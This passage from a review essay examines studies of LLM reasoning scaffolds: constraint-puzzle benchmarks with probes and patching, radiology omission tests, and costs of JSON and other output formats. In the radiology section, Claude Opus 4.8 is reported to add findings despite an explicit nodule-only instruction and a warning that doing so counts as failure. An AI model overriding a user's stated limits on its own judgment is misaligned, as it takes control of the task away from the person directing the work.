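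selectivity = share of "drive" answers when the car is needed − share of "drive" answers when it is not

A model that always gives the same answer has a selectivity of 0, and a perfect model has 1. Averaging the accuracy on the two prompts puts the same information on a percentage scale. Suppose a model answers each prompt ten times, first without a scaffold and then with one:

| | "Drive" for the wash | "Drive" for the gift card | Accuracy on the wash alone | Selectivity | Average accuracy |
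|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 70% | 0.5 | 75% |
| Scaffold | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 100% | 0.2 | 60% |

The scaffold makes the model worse across the two prompts, because answering "drive" now depends less on whether anyone needs the car. It adds 30 points on the wash prompt, which looks like a complete fix if that prompt is considered alone. Both of Jo's studies measured only the wash prompt.

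### Testing whether the constraint is present but unused

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, combined this kind of control with probes and patching. They took 100 scenarios from the benchmark and used four versions of each:

- Active: the constraint applies, but the prompt does not state it.
- Removed: the tempting cue stays, but the constraint no longer applies.
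- Explicit: the Active prompt with a sentence that states the constraint.
- Salience control: the Active prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length, to check whether any extra sentence would help.

Across 14 models, accuracy was 2 to 29 points higher on the Explicit version than on the salience control, so stating the constraint usually helped more than adding text. The researchers used two open models for probes and patching. Qwen3-14B was about equally accurate on the two main versions, Active (76.2%) and Removed (76.5%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.5% on Active and 86.8% on Removed, so it missed an active constraint more often than it applied a removed one.

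The paper proposes four conditions. Knowledge requires that a probe can distinguish Active prompts from Removed ones. Symmetry requires that it works about equally well for both. Routing requires that the probe's reading correlates with the model's preference for the right answer. Repair requires that copying in a hidden state from the Explicit version improves the Active answer and leaves the Removed answer roughly unchanged. A model that passes every test except routing has what the paper calls a bottleneck, meaning it represents the constraint but does not reliably act on it.

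| Condition | Measurement | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Probe accuracy | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | Difference in accuracy between the two versions | Up to 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Rank correlation | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, Active | Shift towards the right answer | Above 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, Removed | Shift in either direction | Up to 1 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

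A nat is a unit on the natural-logarithm scale. The researchers measured each preference as

gap = ln(probability of the right answer / probability of the tempting answer)

Adding one nat to the gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, so a shift of 6.38 nats multiplies them by about 590. A shift of −0.07 nats lowers them by about 7%.

The low routing figures are the paper's evidence that the models do not reliably act on the constraint, but a perfect model could also get a low figure. The right answer is "drive" in the Active car wash prompt and "walk" in the Removed one, so a perfect model would have a high gap on both, while the probe would read high on the first and low on the second. If the researchers pooled the two versions, the correlation between the gap and the probe reading would be near zero for that model. The paper does not say whether they pooled them.

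### What the probe may have read

The knowledge test has the same weakness as the triage probe, because its two classes of prompts differ in wording. In the car wash pair, a probe could separate the prompts perfectly by detecting traces of the words "gift card", even if the model had inferred nothing about where the car must be.

*The Model Says Walk* reports an audit of 100 pairs from the benchmark. The two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average, and only four pairs differed by little more than the constraint itself. Li, Krishnan and Padman built their prompts from the same benchmark, so their pairs probably differ about as much. They kept all versions of a scenario together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so a probe can't succeed by memorising scenarios, but it could still learn phrases that recur across many rewrites.

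The results by layer suggest that wording accounts for much of the score. At layer 0, a probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token was correct 59.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 56.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 80.0% by layer 3 of 40 in Qwen3-14B and 82.0% by layer 2 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B. By those layers, the probe already had about two thirds of its eventual advantage over guessing in Qwen3-14B and more than four fifths in GPT-OSS-20B. This early in the model, the hidden state at the last token can mainly reflect which words came before it.

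Qwen3-14B's later rise from 80.0% to 94.5% at layer 27 might reflect an inference about the constraint, or later layers might encode the same wording in a form that a linear probe can separate more easily. The paper reports neither a control task nor a classifier trained on the words alone, either of which would help distinguish these explanations. A harder test would train the probe on scenarios where an object has to be present and test it on scenarios where a shop does not offer the service. The two sets would share few of the words that signal a constraint, so success would be better evidence of a shared representation of "this plan can't work".

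### What the patching shows

In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the average gap on Active prompts by a large 6.38 nats, from +1.40 to +7.78. The odds in favour of the right answer rose from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. Much of that gain could have come from making correct answers more certain, so the shift doesn't show how many wrong answers became right, and the paper does not report that number.

The donor prompt also states the constraint, so patching may have added that information to the Active run rather than released something already there. The same objection applies to Ding and Zhang's patching. Qwen3-14B's result is more informative than theirs in one respect, because the same kind of donor state shifted Removed prompts by only −0.84 nats. After patching, the Active and Removed runs of a scenario have an identical state at the last token of that layer. Any difference in their answers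 must come from what later layers take from the rest of the prompt, so the patch did not simply insert a finished "drive" answer.

The paper calls GPT-OSS-20B a "textbook routing failure" because the constraint is decodable but the model never uses it. However, the paper's own definition requires the repair to succeed, which it did in Qwen3-14B but not in GPT-OSS-20B. One possible explanation, which Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge, is that patching one layer may be too little. Another is that GPT-OSS-20B normally writes some reasoning before it answers. Its next word at the end of the prompt is not yet an answer, so the probabilities of the two answer words there may mean little. Its starting gaps of 0.49 and 0.05 nats, both close to indifference, are consistent with this.

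A simpler experiment in *The Model Says Walk* suggests that the constraint has some influence on the answer. The researchers made seven open models choose between "walk" and "drive" without reasoning first, and compared the probabilities of the two words. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. The models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, whereas they would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance if the need for the car had determined the answer. But the preference for walking was weaker for the car wash, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 nats depending on the model.

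On this account, the short distance and the need for the car both affect the answer, and the distance usually has the larger effect. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the puzzle at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

However, a sentence about washing a car could make "drive" more likely by word association alone, so the difference between the two trips may not come from the constraint. When the researchers masked or replaced only the goal, the effects were small and went in both directions, which favours word association over an inference about where the car has to be. Qwen3-14B's average preference for walking to the car wash was 12.0 nats, so if the two studies' measurements are comparable, even the 6.38-nat patch would not have changed its answer to the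 original puzzle.

### Do scaffolds make models over-apply the constraint?

Li, Krishnan and Padman also tested whether prompting could close the gap, and reached a conclusion much less favourable to scaffolds than Jo's. They tried four instructions on ten models: think step by step, list the preconditions, break the goal into steps or resources, and imagine that the most obvious resource is missing. On average, these instructions raised accuracy on Active prompts by only 1 to 4 points, while accuracy on Removed prompts fell by 42 to 48 points.

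Thinking mode produced the same pattern. In four models that support it, accuracy on Removed prompts was at most 22%, compared with 60% to 79% in the baseline runs, and a larger thinking budget made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that all these methods lead the model to mention the prerequisite, and the model then acts on it whether or not it applies. In the gift card example, the model would write that a car wash needs a car and then tell the car's owner to drive there unnecessarily.

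If this is right, the instruction to think step by step lowers accuracy as much as the two scaffolds that prescribe what to write, so structure is not the cause. But there are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The paper's appendix notes that DeepSeek R1 always reasons before it answers and has no setting for how much. Its "thinking mode" runs should therefore match its baseline runs, but its accuracy on Removed prompts was 76% in the baseline and 17% to 20% in the thinking-mode test. The same set of results also includes an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6.

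Grading is a likely cause of the collapse on Removed prompts. Li, Krishnan and Padman used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge every answer. *The Model Says Walk* tested a judge that was given a description of the scenario that still included the original constraint. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed prompts as wrong. When it saw only the question, the right answer and the reply, it made no mistakes. It is unclear whether the judge in the earlier study saw the wrong description, but if it did, scores would collapse on Removed prompts and stay intact on Active ones.

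*The Model Says Walk* shares three authors with the earlier study and repeated its four prompting strategies on better data. The researchers wrote 100 new pairs in which a single small edit reverses the right answer. For example, changing a couch to a lamp makes it possible to carry the item home on foot. Human raters checked every pair, models chose between two labelled options, and a fixed program read their choices. The table compares the effect of the goal-decomposition prompt in the two studies, in percentage points. "Over-application" is the share of Removed prompts on which the model acted as if the constraint still held.

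| Model | Active accuracy, judged study | Active accuracy, new pairs | Over-application, judged study | Over-application, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.6 | −1.0 | +35.4 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +3.9 | +3.3 | +56.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | +0.4 | +48.1 | +1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.6 | −5.4 | +59.6 | +0.2 |

The large harm disappears in all but one case, with over-application changing by between −3.6 and +7.3 points across the four strategies and all models. The exception was telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine the resource missing, which raised over-application by 30.8 points, perhaps because the model then answered the imagined question instead of the real one. Models also over-apply constraints without any such prompt. The ten models tested on the new pairs did so on 12% to 39% of Removed trials, compared with 10% for the human raters.

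The large benefit also disappears. Thinking step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013 in either direction, and the two scaffolds changed it by between −0.056 and +0.041. Only one of these 12 results remained significant after correction for multiple testing, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 with goal decomposition. Free-form reasoning and scaffolds therefore differed little on the same items. This test used no probes, so it provides only the output half of the four-figure comparison.

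Results from GPT-5.4 directly test whether Jo's result carries over to other models. All of its errors on Active prompts came from scenarios like the car wash, where something has to be present. It chose correctly in 47% of those trials. Goal decomposition, which prompts the model to break the goal into steps and resources, raised its overall Active accuracy by 0.4 of a possible 8.4 points, so nearly all of its car-wash-type failures remained.

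Scaffolds may be able to help more than that result indicates, because models had to put their choice on the first line of the reply. If the scaffolded runs kept this format, as the description suggests, a model without a separate thinking phase had to choose before writing the steps. Jo blamed this order for STAR's failure in the longer prompt. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before its visible reply, is the only model that a scaffold clearly helped. One model is too few to confirm the explanation, and GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons first, did worse with goal decomposition.

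### An open check and a fixed one

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared a loose instruction with a rigid one more directly in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They built 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the flaw and declining to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases.

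For four models, the researchers revisited cases in which the model had noticed the flaw but carried out the request anyway. When asked about the relevant fact on its own, the model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. This establishes, without relying on a probe, that the models generally knew the relevant facts, but not how much of that knowledge their hidden states contained while they worked on the original request.

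Wu and colleagues then tried three instructions on two models. The first told the model to first check whether the task was feasible, without specifying how. The second required step-by-step reasoning with an explicit verdict on feasibility before the model could continue. The third warned that the request might contain an impossible premise. All three helped, the first most and the second least. The researchers suggest that the second instruction's rigid format sometimes produced a perfunctory verdict that didn't affect the later reasoning.

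That would mean the scaffold made the model state something without using it, but the study did not test this explanation, for instance by changing the verdict and checking whether the plan changed. The benchmark also contains only impossible requests. A model must identify the flaw to succeed, so a bare refusal does not count. But without feasible requests, the study can't show whether the instructions also made models find flaws in requests that had none, the kind of error the gift card question is designed to catch.

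## Radiology reports: what a narrow instruction leaves out

In the car wash puzzle, models failed to supply a fact that the prompt left unstated. They can also leave out a fact that the prompt states, if the instruction directs them to something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with 64 short descriptions of imaging results. Each paired one of eight lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer) with one of eight other findings that a doctor would need to know about, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart.

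Shin gave each description to four models under three instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the exclusive one told the model to report only the nodule. Under the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. Under the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Under the exclusive instruction, no model reported it.

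The results from the focused instruction matter most, because it left the models free to add a warning. It also fixes the goal, which is one of the things a scaffold does. However, the open instruction sets a different goal instead of leaving the reasoning free, so Shin did not compare a scaffold with free-form reasoning on the same task.

### How Shin measured the gap

Each reply scores 1 if it reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. For one model and one description,

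gap = R_open − R_task

where R_open is the score under the open instruction and R_task the score under a narrower one. The model's overall gap is the average over the descriptions for which R_open is 1. If a model misses a finding even when the prompt asks for everything, it may be unable to recognise it, and its silence under the narrow instruction then proves nothing about the instruction. Suppose a model reports the finding in 8 of 10 cases under the open instruction, and in 2 of those 8 under the focused one. Its gap is 6/8, or 0.75, and the other two cases don't count.

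This rule can produce a gap even when the instruction has no effect. A model that mentioned the finding in a random 80% of its replies under either instruction would have a gap of 0.20, because its narrow replies would omit the finding in one in five of the cases where its open replies mentioned it. The text results avoid this problem because nearly all the open replies mentioned the finding.

The scoring is a bigger concern because the two language models that judged the replies, though they agreed closely, read only the first 1,500 characters of each. A warning at the end of a long work-up would have counted as an omission. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the focused test and had the judges read whole replies. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported the finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate, though changes to the models might also explain the increase. Most of the omissions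 remained, and failure at the task doesn't explain them, because the two models completed the nodule work-up in about nine out of ten cases.

Shin also varied how many questions about the nodule the prompt contained, using 24 of the descriptions. With no questions, the models reported every dangerous finding. With one, they reported almost none, and their replies averaged only 189 characters. Haiku's rate then rose from zero with one question to 88% with three, as replies grew longer. This is evidence against the explanation that a narrow task uses up the model's attention, because further questions should then have kept the rate low. The OpenAI models stayed at zero however many further questions the prompt contained. Shin concludes that the breadth of reply the prompt calls for is what matters, which fits Haiku's results much better than those of the OpenAI models.

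The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the focused instruction asked for the status of the vehicle ahead. The models still reported 58% to 97% of other hazards, such as a child entering the road. Shin attributes this to the hazards being more striking. But the driving instruction also asked for less detail than the nodule work-up, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

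### The gorilla experiments and the pasted star

The design comes from research on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla costume or a woman with an umbrella walked among the players for five seconds. The experimenters then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen the gorilla or the woman with the umbrella. Of 192 viewers, 46% had not noticed the unexpected figure.

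Drew and colleagues tested the same idea with experts in 2013. They put an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules. Twenty of them (83%) missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it (recounted in Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*).

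In a version for models, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto one lung in 12 chest images. Shin used two instructions, a narrow one to count the pairs of ribs carefully and an open one to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. Shin also ran the open instruction on images without a pasted object to see how often models would report one anyway.

| Model | Reported the star while counting | Reported the star when open | Invented an object when open |
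|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 79% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% | 0% |

The last column shows a weakness in the open instruction, whose wording strongly suggests that something odd is in the picture. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 4 of 11 clean images, so some of its correct reports may have been guesses. But guessing can't explain the whole difference between 36% and 96%. Shin later found that two of the 12 images were not X-rays and that two others were duplicates. Without these images, the OpenAI models still never mentioned the object while counting, and no model mentioned it only while counting, which would sometimes happen if the differences were due to random variation.

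### A reasoning model, a model that resisted and a second pass

Shin tested three more models on 24 of the text descriptions. GPT-5, which reasons before it replies, reported none of the dangerous findings under either narrow instruction, so reasoning did not prevent the omission. The evidence for the focused instruction is limited, because GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. This left only 9 usable pairs of replies for that instruction and 21 for the exclusive one. Even if GPT-5's true report rate were 28%, it would omit the finding in all 9 about one time in 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of the findings under the narrow instructions.

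Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83% to 96%. In one reply it introduced the extra finding as one "I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then told it that any mention of other findings, or any safety caveat, would count as failing the task, and it still reported 96%. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers. That would explain why the results differ more by developer than by model size, although Shin couldn't check this without access to the training.

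For the other models, Shin tested a fix in which a second model checks the report. GPT-4o mini wrote a focused report on each of 24 descriptions and left out every dangerous finding. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and told it to flag anything critical that was missing. It caught all 24 omissions. On 24 descriptions with no dangerous findings, it raised three false alerts but invented no acute findings.

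Sonnet's success is not very surprising, because it had the full description and an open instruction, and it had already reported nearly every finding under those conditions in the main test. The experiment shows that a second, open-ended step can make up for a narrow first step, but it doesn't show what GPT-4o mini had represented internally. If 10 of 1,000 scans contained a second danger, the same rates would also give about 124 false alerts for 10 real ones.

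### Is the model only following instructions?

One objection is that a model asked only about a nodule is doing what the user wanted. Shin replies that the same is true of people, who miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. On this view, the task narrows attention in both cases because the instruction is being followed. Shin also gives medical examples, including a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in an eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

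The reply overlooks that Simons and Chabris never told viewers to keep quiet about anything. They told viewers what to watch and then asked what they had seen. The exclusive instruction tells models to leave out everything else, so a report rate of zero may only show that they followed it. Hults and colleagues require a test of inattentional blindness to measure noticing directly, either by asking or by recording an action that clearly reveals it. Shin counted only what the models mentioned without being asked. A model that detected something but left it out would therefore count as having omitted it, even though a viewer who saw the gorilla and didn't think it worth mentioning would count as having noticed it.

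Asking the model afterwards wouldn't solve this, because the description would still be in its context and the model could reread it, whereas a viewer can't replay the video.

It is harder to explain the omission as obedience under the focused instruction, because that instruction forbade nothing and a doctor who asked for a nodule work-up would still want to hear about a collapsed lung. But a model might recognise the collapsed lung and treat it as outside the request. Opus 4.8 mentioned the danger under a nodule-only instruction, so a model can recognise it even with that instruction. One way to test the others, which Shin did not try, would be to keep the work-up and add that urgent findings are welcome. If the models then reported the collapsed lung, they had probably been keeping to the limits of the request. The reply is much stronger as an argument about safety, because the omission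 harms the patient whichever explanation is right.

The closest human parallel to Shin's comparison is a study by Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, *The invisible breast cancer* (2021). They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on a series of scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across, and 66% of the radiologists missed it. Another 30 radiologists saw the same scan with a checklist of possible abnormalities, and only one missed the mass. However, the checklist named a breast mass, so it gave more help than Shin's open text instruction.

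Inattentional blindness in humans may be partly a failure to report. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) briefly showed an unexpected red line to people who were judging the arms of a cross. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. As a group, they had kept some information that they denied having. The forced choice recovered it, much as a probe recovers information from a model's hidden states. Shin's study has no equivalent of that forced choice.

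### What the hidden states would have to show

Shin tested commercial models through their public interfaces and did not read their hidden states. The results show that a model can report a finding under one instruction and omit it under another. Unlike the triage probes, they provide no evidence that the model internally represented the finding when it left it out. The same limit applies to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), in which OpenAI's o3 identified 83% of the flaws in requests when the researchers asked about them and 31% when they didn't.

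In the text study, the words "tension pneumothorax" were in the prompt, so a probe that detected them would prove very little. It would be better to train a probe to distinguish dangerous second findings from harmless ones and apply it while the model writes its nodule report. If the probe's scores were equal under the focused and open instructions, that would suggest neglect, as in the travel example.

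With images, a model may never extract the finding from the picture. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports probes for pneumothorax on the hidden state that feeds the answer. On one set of X-rays, the AUROC was 0.819 for MedGemma, a medical model, but only 0.545 for Qwen, close to guessing. Part of the signal came from chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers limited the positive cases to those without a drain, the AUROC for another medical model, Lingshu, fell from 0.786 to 0.598.

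*MedProb* (2026) describes cases closer to neglect. In one, a model correctly described the shape and colour of a tissue sample but inferred a false diagnosis from them and answered wrongly, while a probe at layer 16 gave the right answer. The examples were chosen from cases where the probe did better, and none compares a narrow instruction with an open one.

### Clues outside the question

In *MixRea*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a related failure with 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Suppose a story mentions in passing that Anna's phone is nearly dead, and the question asks what would happen if her train were late. Each option pairs two events, and the right one might be that she waits at the station and can't call her friend. One of the wrong options also has her waiting at the station but pairs this with an unrelated event, so a model that ignores the phone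 may choose it.

Cai and colleagues measure consistency by whether a model answers every question about a story correctly. The best of 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 42.8% on consistency and answered 67.9% of individual questions correctly. Stories had 3.34 questions on average, so a model with that accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get every question about a story right only about 27% of the time. The low consistency score is therefore weak evidence of the unstable reasoning that Cai and colleagues infer from it.

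The errors are also weaker evidence of neglect than the headline figure suggests. Gemini chose the option with the unrelated event 9.4% of the time and got the explicit question wrong 8.6% of the time. By subtraction, its remaining errors, 14.1% of answers, contradicted the clue, which could come from overlooking it or from reasoning badly about it. The models were still relatively accurate when only the clue mattered, so they could usually reason from it. Their accuracy fell when they had to combine the clue with the explicit question, which is consistent with neglect. But it also fell, though less, when the researchers stated the clue's information outright, so part of the difficulty is combining two pieces of information.

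MixRea compares a loose reasoning prompt with a structured one. Across ten models, chain-of-thought prompting changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +2.6 points. Cai and colleagues' structured prompt makes the model write questions about the causes and consequences of each sentence in the story, select the useful ones and then answer. It raised accuracy in all ten models, by 0.9 to 5.3 points, and beat chain of thought in nine. Chance could explain any one of the smaller gains, but it is unlikely to explain an improvement in every model. The structured prompt may have helped by making the model consider each sentence before it had a reason to skip any. Whether the model reasons before answering may also matter, as in the car wash tests. The standard prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, and the chain-of-thought runs may have kept that order.

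## JSON, fixed steps and yes/no answers: what format requirements cost

The order of reasoning and answer also explains part of an older dispute about JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields for other software to read. A developer might require every reply to have a "reason" field and an "answer" field. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that such requirements make models reason worse. In one test, models had to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

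Claude 3 Haiku solved 87.0% of grade-school maths problems when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 23.4% when it also specified the fields. On the same problems, 60% of the model's JSON replies had errors that kept a program from reading them, so much of the drop may come from bad syntax rather than worse reasoning. JSON mode sometimes raised accuracy in classification tasks, perhaps because it limited models to the permitted answers.

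The company .txt, which sells software for structured output, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*, in November 2024. Kurt pointed out that a prompt behind one of the worst JSON scores contained the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. Kurt wrote a better prompt for the last-letter task. With it, Llama-3-8B got 73% right when it was free to break the format and 77% when software enforced the format.

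With 150 questions, that difference is only six answers, so it is weak evidence that enforcement helps. Both runs used a prompt that asked for JSON. Kurt therefore showed that enforcing the format did no harm when the prompt already asked for it, but did not test whether asking for JSON does harm.

### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately. Software usually enforces a format through constrained decoding. The decoder is the part of the system that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and a constrained decoder first rules out every token that would break the format:

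p′(t) = p(t) · v(t) / Σ p(u) · v(u)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, v(t) is 1 if the format allows t at that point and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose a model gives 70% to "Let", 27% to a quotation mark and 3% to a closing bracket, and the format allows only the last two. The decoder removes "Let" and rescales the others to 90% and 10%. Because the decoder checks only one token at a time, it can steer the model into text that the model would rarely have written.

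Lee and colleagues compared three conditions: free-form answers, a prompt that requests a format, and the same prompt with constrained decoding. The total loss then splits into two parts:

total loss = (free-form accuracy − accuracy with the request) + (accuracy with the request − accuracy with the request and the constraint)

The tests covered six open models and four commercial ones on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the open models, a request that included the format's rules and some examples lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the constraint lowered them by another 1.6. The table averages over several versions of the request, with thinking mode off.

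| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change with a request | Change with a request and a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
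| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons on the open models, one for each combination of model, task, format and decoder. They found 72 significant losses and 4 significant gains. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 3.6 of each, which could explain the gains but not the number of losses. The science test contributed only 7 of the 76 significant results, partly because it has just 198 questions.

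The three newer commercial models performed no worse when the prompt merely requested a format, but constrained decoding severely reduced GPT-5.4 nano's performance in formats other than JSON. Its maths accuracy fell by 59 points in XML, where it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation. Constrained decoding is therefore a minor cause of lost performance on average, but it can be the main cause for a particular model.

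Some requests for structure helped. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on logic puzzles in most formats, and Lee and colleagues found that the two models' free-form failures on these puzzles were mostly real reasoning errors. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form replies by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. The JSON format had a reasoning field for it to complete first, which improved its score.

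### Why reasoning first helps

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of having the model reason before formatting its answer. In the first, the model answered freely and then converted its answer in a second call, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Turning on thinking mode, the second way, improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. With thinking mode off, the format lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 5 to 11 points per task, but with it on, the format did not lower them.

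Recovered reasoning can't account for all of the gain from the second call. On the science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher after conversion than in free form, even though the second call only had to reformat the model's existing answer. Either the second call corrected some mistakes or the scoring program had missed some correct free-form answers.

Reply length may partly explain the original losses. In 71% of cases the structured reply was shorter than the free-form one, typically by about 160 tokens. Answers most often went from right to wrong when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer. A format that shortens the written reasoning may leave the model fewer steps to work out the answer.

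But a changed answer is weak evidence that the format caused an error. When the prompt requested a format, the open models wrongly answered 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in free form. With free-form accuracy at 61.5%, that is about 15 questions in every 100. Overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11 other questions in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Counting only the questions that went from right to wrong would greatly overstate the harm.

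### How much the format asks for

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format hurts performance depends on how close a model is to its limits. Fan gave four models 100 hard competition problems, using three prompts. The first was a short request to think step by step (82 characters). The second gave a long JSON schema (1,774 characters) with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The third asked for the same content in ordinary prose and was roughly as long as the JSON prompt (1,280 characters).

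GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the short request, 53.7% with the prose version and 34.3% with JSON. Long instructions therefore explain about 9 of the 28 points lost, and the JSON schema the other 19. Fan also varied how much the schema required, in separate runs with slightly different baselines:

| Required output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
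| JSON, answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON, one reasoning field | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON, separate steps | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| JSON, full schema | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

JSON with a single reasoning field barely reduced these models' performance. The losses came from schemas that left no room for reasoning or prescribed it in great detail. This helps reconcile Fan's results with those of Lee and colleagues, who used simple schemas and found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies agree on that model when the schema is simple.

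Fan argues that a model has limited capacity, so tracking brackets and fields competes with solving the problem. The evidence for this is mixed. Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which cut off 49% of its answers under the full schema. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free form. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's explanation, because its replies never reached the limit and raising it barely helped.

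Claude Sonnet 4.6 is Fan's main example of a model with capacity to spare, since it scored about 89% with or without the schema. But when Fan later repeated one test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Whatever the cause, the drop makes Sonnet poor evidence that strong models are unaffected by format requirements.

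Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Accuracy fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON, which Fan presents as evidence that the best commercial models lose accuracy too. The net loss was seven problems, because the model solved ten only in free form and three only in JSON. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. With extended thinking on, JSON accuracy was 94.7%. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nano predate the best models of late 2026, so these results may not apply to current ones.

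### Rules that forbid common sense

A prompt can restrict what knowledge a model may use, just as the fields in a schema restrict where it puts its reasoning. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compares "think step by step" with a prompt called Sculpting, which describes the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", requires it to show every calculation and forbids it from using outside common sense.

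On 100 grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with Sculpting and 93% with the free-form prompt. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With 16 invited guests, the answer is 12 bags. With the free-form prompt, GPT-4o applied the reduction for absent guests twice and got 9, whereas with Sculpting it took the wording literally and got 12.

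The result reversed with GPT-5. Khan calls this the Prompting Inversion. On 1,317 problems, the model scored 94.00% with Sculpting and 96.36% in free form. One problem says that a phone is "two times older" than another that is one year old. GPT-5 took this to mean two years old in free form, as most people would, but with Sculpting it added twice the age to the original age and got three.

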